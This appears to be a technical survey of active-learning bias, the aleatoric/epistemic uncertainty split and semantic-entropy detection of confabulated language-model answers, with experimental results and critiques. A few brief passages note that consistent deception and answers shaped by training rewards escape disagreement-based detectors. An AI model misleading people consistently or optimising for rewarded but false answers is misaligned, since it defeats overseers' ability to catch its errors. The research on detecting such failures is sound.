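Active learning deliberately collects an unrepresentative sample. Training normally minimises the average loss on the labelled examples as an estimate of the average loss on all the data. If the labelled examples are unusually hard, this estimate is too high and training minimises the wrong objective. MacKay's Bayesian argument for dismissing the problem assumes that the model is correctly specified.

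Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived a correction that gives each labelled example a weight. For the *m*-th of *M* examples chosen from a pool of *N*, picked with probability *q*ₘ, the weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

If examples are chosen uniformly at random, *q*ₘ is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and every weight is 1. When the pool is much larger than the labelled set, an example that was twice as likely to be picked as under uniform choice has a weight of about 1/2. The team proved that the weighted average is unbiased for a fixed model if every unlabelled example has some chance of being picked. Sampling by score can meet this condition, but always picking the highest-scoring example does not.

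The correction improved linear regression, where a few unusual points can tilt the whole line. In Bayesian neural networks it removed the bias, but the trained networks were usually slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, which makes a flexible network's loss on its training examples look too low. Choosing hard examples makes the loss look too high, so the two errors partly cancel unless the correction removes the second. Their measurements on digits supported this explanation, since the two errors were similar in size and opposite in sign.

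They recommend correcting for the bias when the model is simple or overfits only slightly. They also recommend it when people use active learning to choose test examples, because no training error then cancels the bias.

### The case against the usual split

People who use BALD often describe it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data could remove. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues dispute that description in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They trace much of the confusion to influential work by Gal and his co-authors in 2016 and 2017.

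According to their analysis, researchers use "aleatoric" for the entropy that would remain in a model's predictions after infinite data, for the randomness in the training or test data, and for the average predictive entropy of the models that are plausible given current data. They use "epistemic" for how much infinite data would reduce predictive entropy, for the entropy of the model's weights, and for the BALD score. These quantities can be equal in special cases but generally differ.

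A coin toss shows how far estimated epistemic uncertainty can be from the uncertainty that more data would remove. Suppose every probability of heads is considered equally plausible. The next toss then has a total entropy of 1 bit, which the usual formula divides into 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Enough tosses will remove the whole bit if the coin has two heads, but none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.28 bits are an average over all the coins considered possible, and may be badly wrong for a particular coin.

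BALD is often a poor estimate of the long-run fall in predictive uncertainty. In some of the experiments that the team examined, plain predictive entropy was a better estimate, yet BALD still chose better training data. The team suggests that BALD works because it estimates how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the weights. In their simulations, BALD estimated this more accurately than it estimated the long-run fall, though they do not claim that this is always true.

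They would replace the split with a calculation that begins with a decision. Let *a* be an action, *z* the unknown quantity and ℓ the loss. Uncertainty is then the loss one expects from the best available action:

$$h[p(z)] = \min_a\, \mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\ell(a, z)]$$

The uncertainty *h* is the variance under squared error and the entropy under a logarithmic loss on probabilities. The value of new data is the expected fall in *h*, which depends on how the data will be collected and how the model will learn from them. With a logarithmic loss and Bayesian updating, this value is BALD if *z* stands for the model's weights and EPIG if it stands for a prediction. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) develops the same approach for other losses.

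This is a clearer account of what people want to know, but the answer is still not easy to obtain. The team acknowledges that getting it requires simulating future labels with a model that may be wrong.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) reaches a related conclusion by proof. Suppose a hidden bit determines the label in region B, but all the training data come from region A, where labels are coin flips unrelated to that bit. The mutual information for a prediction in B stays at 1 bit however much data one collects from A, but a single label from B removes it. Under this usual measure, the uncertainty is therefore epistemic, even though more of the same training data cannot reduce it. Young keeps the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty but divides epistemic uncertainty into two kinds, one that more of the same data would remove and one that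 only data from elsewhere would remove.

The example is deliberately extreme, since even a small share of training data from B would eventually resolve the question, though a very small share could require more labels than any realistic budget allows. Many researchers still use the older terms. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025), for instance, uses them to split uncertainty in models that learn from examples in their input.

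### Choosing data for pretrained models

Random choice of training data is harder to improve on when a model has already learned a good deal from pretraining. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection of preference data, in which people or another model judge which of two answers is better. The method picked prompts on which the language model was uncertain, then filtered the pairs of answers by the difference in their estimated quality. It did little or no better than random choice with the same budget. One likely reason is that the model had generated the candidate answers itself, so even a random sample was relevant to its training.

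BALD also has practical problems. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) used it to choose examples for fine-tuning models that handle both text and images. Scoring candidates was the main bottleneck, so the researchers scored only 1,000 random examples in each round and took the ten with the highest scores. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports that BALD failed to keep the classes balanced on GoEmotions, a set of texts labelled by emotion, where some emotions are rare.

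EPIG has been easier to adapt. Hu and Mussmann (2025) extended it to batches in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* and reported better results than other methods on a variety of datasets. They kept the large pretrained model fixed and trained only a simple Bayesian classifier on its outputs, so they did not need a posterior over millions of weights.

*When, Where, How* (2026) does without that posterior and instead uses models pretrained to make predictions from a table of labelled examples supplied as input. The method values a candidate by adding it to the table with each possible label in turn and measuring how much the predictions for the target rows change.

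## Semantic entropy and the detection of made-up answers

The measures in the earlier sections apply to a fixed list of outcomes, such as the ten digits or yes and no. A language model's answer can be almost any sequence of words, and many sequences mean the same thing. If a model answers one question with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", predictive entropy computed over the wording is high, even though the answers agree. In 2023, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy, which is computed over the meanings instead.

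### Confabulation and other errors

People now call almost any false output of a language model a hallucination. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tried to detect only one kind, which they call confabulation. A confabulated answer is wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model might correctly answer "KRAS G12C" and on the next try incorrectly answer "KRAS G12D".

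Other errors can look the same to a reader but have different causes. A model trained on texts that repeat a popular misconception may repeat it every time. It may also consistently apply faulty reasoning, or give misleading answers because training rewarded them. Asking again does not expose these errors if the answer stays the same. The team thought putting them all under one name was unhelpful because they need different remedies.

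### Entropy over meanings

The method first samples several answers to the same question from the same model, then groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but the two belong in separate groups because the second does not specify the city.

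A second language model checks for entailment. This can be a small model trained for the task, such as DeBERTa, or a general one, such as GPT-3.5. Its input includes the question, because an answer like "Paris" makes no claim on its own. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

The remaining steps are arithmetic. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The probability of an answer *s* to a question *x* is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a meaning *c* is the sum over all answers that express it:

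$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} \prod_{i} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Semantic entropy is the entropy of these totals:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the sums cover only the sampled ones, and the group probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Long answers also have low probabilities because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used the average log-probability per token instead of the total, a correction they admit has little theoretical justification.

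The team proposed a discrete version of semantic entropy for models whose companies do not reveal token probabilities. It only counts answers. If *n* of *M* sampled answers fall into a group, it takes the group's probability to be *n*/*M*.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers, which fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2 by meaning. The discrete semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats. Counting each wording separately would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, whatever the answers meant. If all ten share one meaning, the semantic entropy is 0, even if that meaning is wrong.

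### From the 2023 paper to *Nature*

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, tested the idea on four openly available OPT language models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. When the largest model got a trivia question wrong, ten sampled answers contained 3.89 distinct meanings on average, compared with 1.89 when it got the question right. Just counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy gave 0.83. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage, the two scores were 0.66 and 0.77. The team also labelled 300 answers by hand to check the grouping, which was 92.7% accurate on the trivia questions and 95.5% on CoQA.

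The team explained what had changed by 2024 in a blog post, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The main change in method was the estimator. The 2023 paper had averaged the log-probabilities of the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \ln p(C_i \mid x)$$

Here |*C*| is the number of groups. The *Nature* version weights each term by the group's probability, as in the definition above. For two groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the older formula gives 1.20 nats and the newer one 0.33, because the older one weights both groups equally. According to OATML, the two estimators should have the same expected value, but the new one gave much better results. The claim about expected values is true of an average over sampled answers, but not of an average over distinct groups, which is what the 2023 formula describes.

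The team also fixed subtle bugs related to tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. These bugs had made the 2023 results much worse. The later experiments used longer answers, newer models and a different grading method, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 0.83.

For the main *Nature* experiment, the team took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google queries and school mathematics. Six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered in full sentences. Each model answered every question ten times, and the team calculated the entropy from these answers. The model then gave one more answer, at a setting that favours the most likely words, and GPT-4 graded it against a reference answer. The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 combinations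 of model and dataset.

| Method | Basis of the score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Meanings of ten sampled answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's probability that its answer is true, after it sees sampled alternatives and a few solved examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Wordings of ten sampled answers | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict correctness | 0.687 |

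An AUROC of 0.790 means that a wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a right one in about four out of five random pairs. Semantic entropy clearly improved on the other methods, and its AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. It also needs no labelled examples, whereas embedding regression does, and got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. But semantic entropy still ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round, so low entropy is weak grounds for trusting any particular answer.

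The grading counted every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard the results as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a principal category of error, because semantic entropy beat embedding regression, which can detect other kinds of error too. This is suggestive at best, since embedding regression may just be a poor detector. The experiment also made guessing more likely, because the team withheld the passages that come with some of the questions. They did so because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. Confabulations may make up a smaller share of errors when a model is given the relevant document.

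Penny-Dimri and colleagues, including Kossen and Gal, later tested the method on questions from a British professional examination in obstetrics and gynaecology. OATML reports that the method identified uncertain responses better than perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model's wording is.

### Checking the claims in a biography

A paragraph contains many claims, and two paragraphs can agree on only some of them. Resampling each sentence does not solve this, because one version may describe a person's family and the next their profession. The entropy would then reflect the order of the facts rather than uncertainty about them.

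Farquhar and colleagues instead checked the claims one at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and used a language model to split the text into 150 factual claims. They checked these by hand and judged 45 to be false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions to which the claim might be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. For each question, the team computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim, then averaged the results over the six questions.

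They relaxed the grouping rule for these short answers, so that two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. If more than half of the answers were refusals such as "unknown", they treated the uncertainty as maximal.

The score detected false claims better than a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Its advantage was greatest when only the most doubtful claims were removed. Once 20% of claims had been removed, P(True) was slightly better. The main source of error was the invented questions, which sometimes did not address the claim's main point. The experiment shows that the approach can work on longer text, but 21 biographies from one model are too few to estimate how often it does.

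### Limits the team acknowledged

The authors acknowledged that semantic entropy does not guarantee that an answer is true, and that it does not detect when a model has learned a false fact or a bad style of reasoning. Kuhn and colleagues had already written that it does not protect against deception. A model that misleads people in the same way every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

Grouping also depends on context. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The algorithm put these in separate groups and flagged a confabulation, though the difference probably did not matter. It made the opposite mistake on a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, treating "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer when only the first is right. OATML advises checking real examples before using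 the method in a product.

The method needs about ten times as much computation as a single answer, because it generates extra answers and compares them. OATML argues that the added reliability will often be worth the few extra pennies per question, and compares the cost with that of having a model reason step by step before it answers.

Farquhar and colleagues also do not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty that the rest of the group's work tries to separate. They describe the errors they detect as caused by a lack of knowledge, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. But their measure is the entropy of one model's outputs, so it rises both when the model lacks knowledge and when a question has more than one correct answer. A criminal trial, for example, may have 6 or 12 jurors depending on the jurisdiction. A well-informed model could give both answers to a question that names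 no country, and its semantic entropy would be high without any gap in its knowledge. Kuhn and colleagues had considered mutual information, which would isolate the epistemic part, but did not use it because it is hard to estimate for very large models.

### How to grade a detector

Any test of a detector also depends on how the researchers decide which answers are wrong. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures how long a sequence of words the answer shares with the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below this threshold whether or not they were true, so a detector could score well just by flagging long answers.

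The researchers asked people to judge 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and a language model acting as judge disagreed. The language model's agreement with the human verdicts was 0.723 and ROUGE's was 0.142. The researchers then used the language model's verdicts to re-evaluate several detectors on three question sets. On one of these, the AUROC of perplexity with a Mistral model fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Semantic entropy's average AUROC changed much less, falling from 0.782 to 0.712 with Mistral and rising from 0.751 to 0.760 with a Llama model. The criticism of ROUGE applies more to the 2023 paper than to the main *Nature* results, for which GPT-4 graded the answers.

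The researchers also found that when they included five example answers in the prompt, the average length of the sampled answers was almost as good a detector as semantic entropy, even though length takes no account of meaning.

| Average AUROC over three question sets | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Average answer length | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |

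*The Illusion of Progress* concludes that answer length can match complex detectors. Length matched semantic entropy on some of the question sets, but not on average. Semantic entropy used ten sampled answers, while perplexity needed only one. Perplexity did slightly better than semantic entropy with Llama but much worse with Mistral.

### A weak result on newer models

Researchers at the bank BNY got much lower scores. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen detectors on seven datasets with four models, including GPT-5.4. The table gives the AUROC of standard semantic entropy with GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1-mini, followed by two alternatives with GPT-5.4. The graded measure uses how similar the answers are, without sorting them into groups. The token measure, TopK, uses token probabilities.

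| Dataset | Standard, GPT-4.1-mini | Standard, GPT-5.4 | Graded, GPT-5.4 | Token, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.508 | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.631 | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.504 | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.504 | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Questions on a short passage | 0.454 | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
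| Questions on long documents | 0.475 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.481 | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 with GPT-5.4, so on several datasets it was no better than guessing. The immediate reason was that the answers often formed a single group, which makes the entropy zero. Among queries with a hallucinated answer, this happened for 39% of the ambiguous questions and 99% of the financial summaries.

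The grouping method is a more likely cause than newer models making their mistakes more consistently, since the scores with GPT-4.1-mini were just as poor. Instead of checking entailment, Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough. In one finance question, the correct date was December 15, 2022, and the model answered December 15, 2021. Two answers that differ by one digit are likely to have very similar embeddings, whereas an entailment check should separate them.

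The graded scores, which use the same embeddings without a cut-off, support this explanation. With GPT-5.4, they raised the AUROC from 0.492 to 0.750 on the summaries and from 0.500 to 0.774 on the cheques. GPT-5.4's answers must therefore have varied in ways that the grouping discarded. The researchers also used the same similarity threshold for every model without retuning it.

The test was small, with 30 to 200 examples per dataset, and on every dataset the leading method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one rival. Unlike the *Nature* experiment, it included several tasks that supplied the source text, and misreading a supplied cheque is a different kind of error from inventing a birthplace. The results are a good reason to keep entailment rather than replace it with embedding similarity, and to test any detector on the model and task at hand. Neither these results nor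 the main *Nature* results, which come from much weaker models, show how the original method would perform with GPT-5.4.

### Cheaper and finer measures

To avoid the computation that sampling requires, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) predicted semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The co-authors of their paper, *Semantic Entropy Probes*, included the AIMS students Schut and Malik.

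To train a probe, the team recorded the hidden state for one answer to each question, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. The probe, a linear classifier, learned to predict from the hidden state whether the entropy was high or low. Once trained, it needs only one answer, and a version that uses the hidden state at the end of the question needs none. Training does not require knowing which answers are correct.

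Kossen and colleagues found that these probes worked better on new tasks than probes trained to predict correctness directly, though not as well as the sampling methods, which need about ten times as much computation. The probes need access to hidden states, which companies often withhold.

Other methods try to keep the information that strict grouping throws away. Kernel Language Entropy, which Kossen and Gal developed with colleagues, measures how similar answers are, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as partly similar rather than identical or unrelated. Spectral Uncertainty also uses degrees of similarity, and tries to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

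Token probabilities can help when all the answers agree. The TopK score of Pawar and colleagues adds the average uncertainty about each token to the variation in confidence between answers. When all the answers formed one group, the median score was higher for hallucinated answers than for sound ones on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of those hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, scored below the median for sound ones. A classifier that combined token and semantic signals was best or joint best in 11 of 26 comparisons, but it needed labelled examples from the task.

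More recently, OATML has used semantic uncertainty to change what a model writes. Errors in a long text tend to multiply, because the model builds later sentences on earlier false ones. Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, use a hallucination detector to check each segment as the model produces it. If the detector flags a segment, the model discards it and tries again, so later text builds only on segments that passed.

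The method can work with any detector, and the team adapted semantic uncertainty for long text. They report substantially fewer hallucinations on standard benchmarks, with text at least as informative as before, without a web search. Resampling works best against errors that vary between attempts. If the model repeats a false claim every time, a detector based on disagreement won't flag it, and the rest of the text will build on it.
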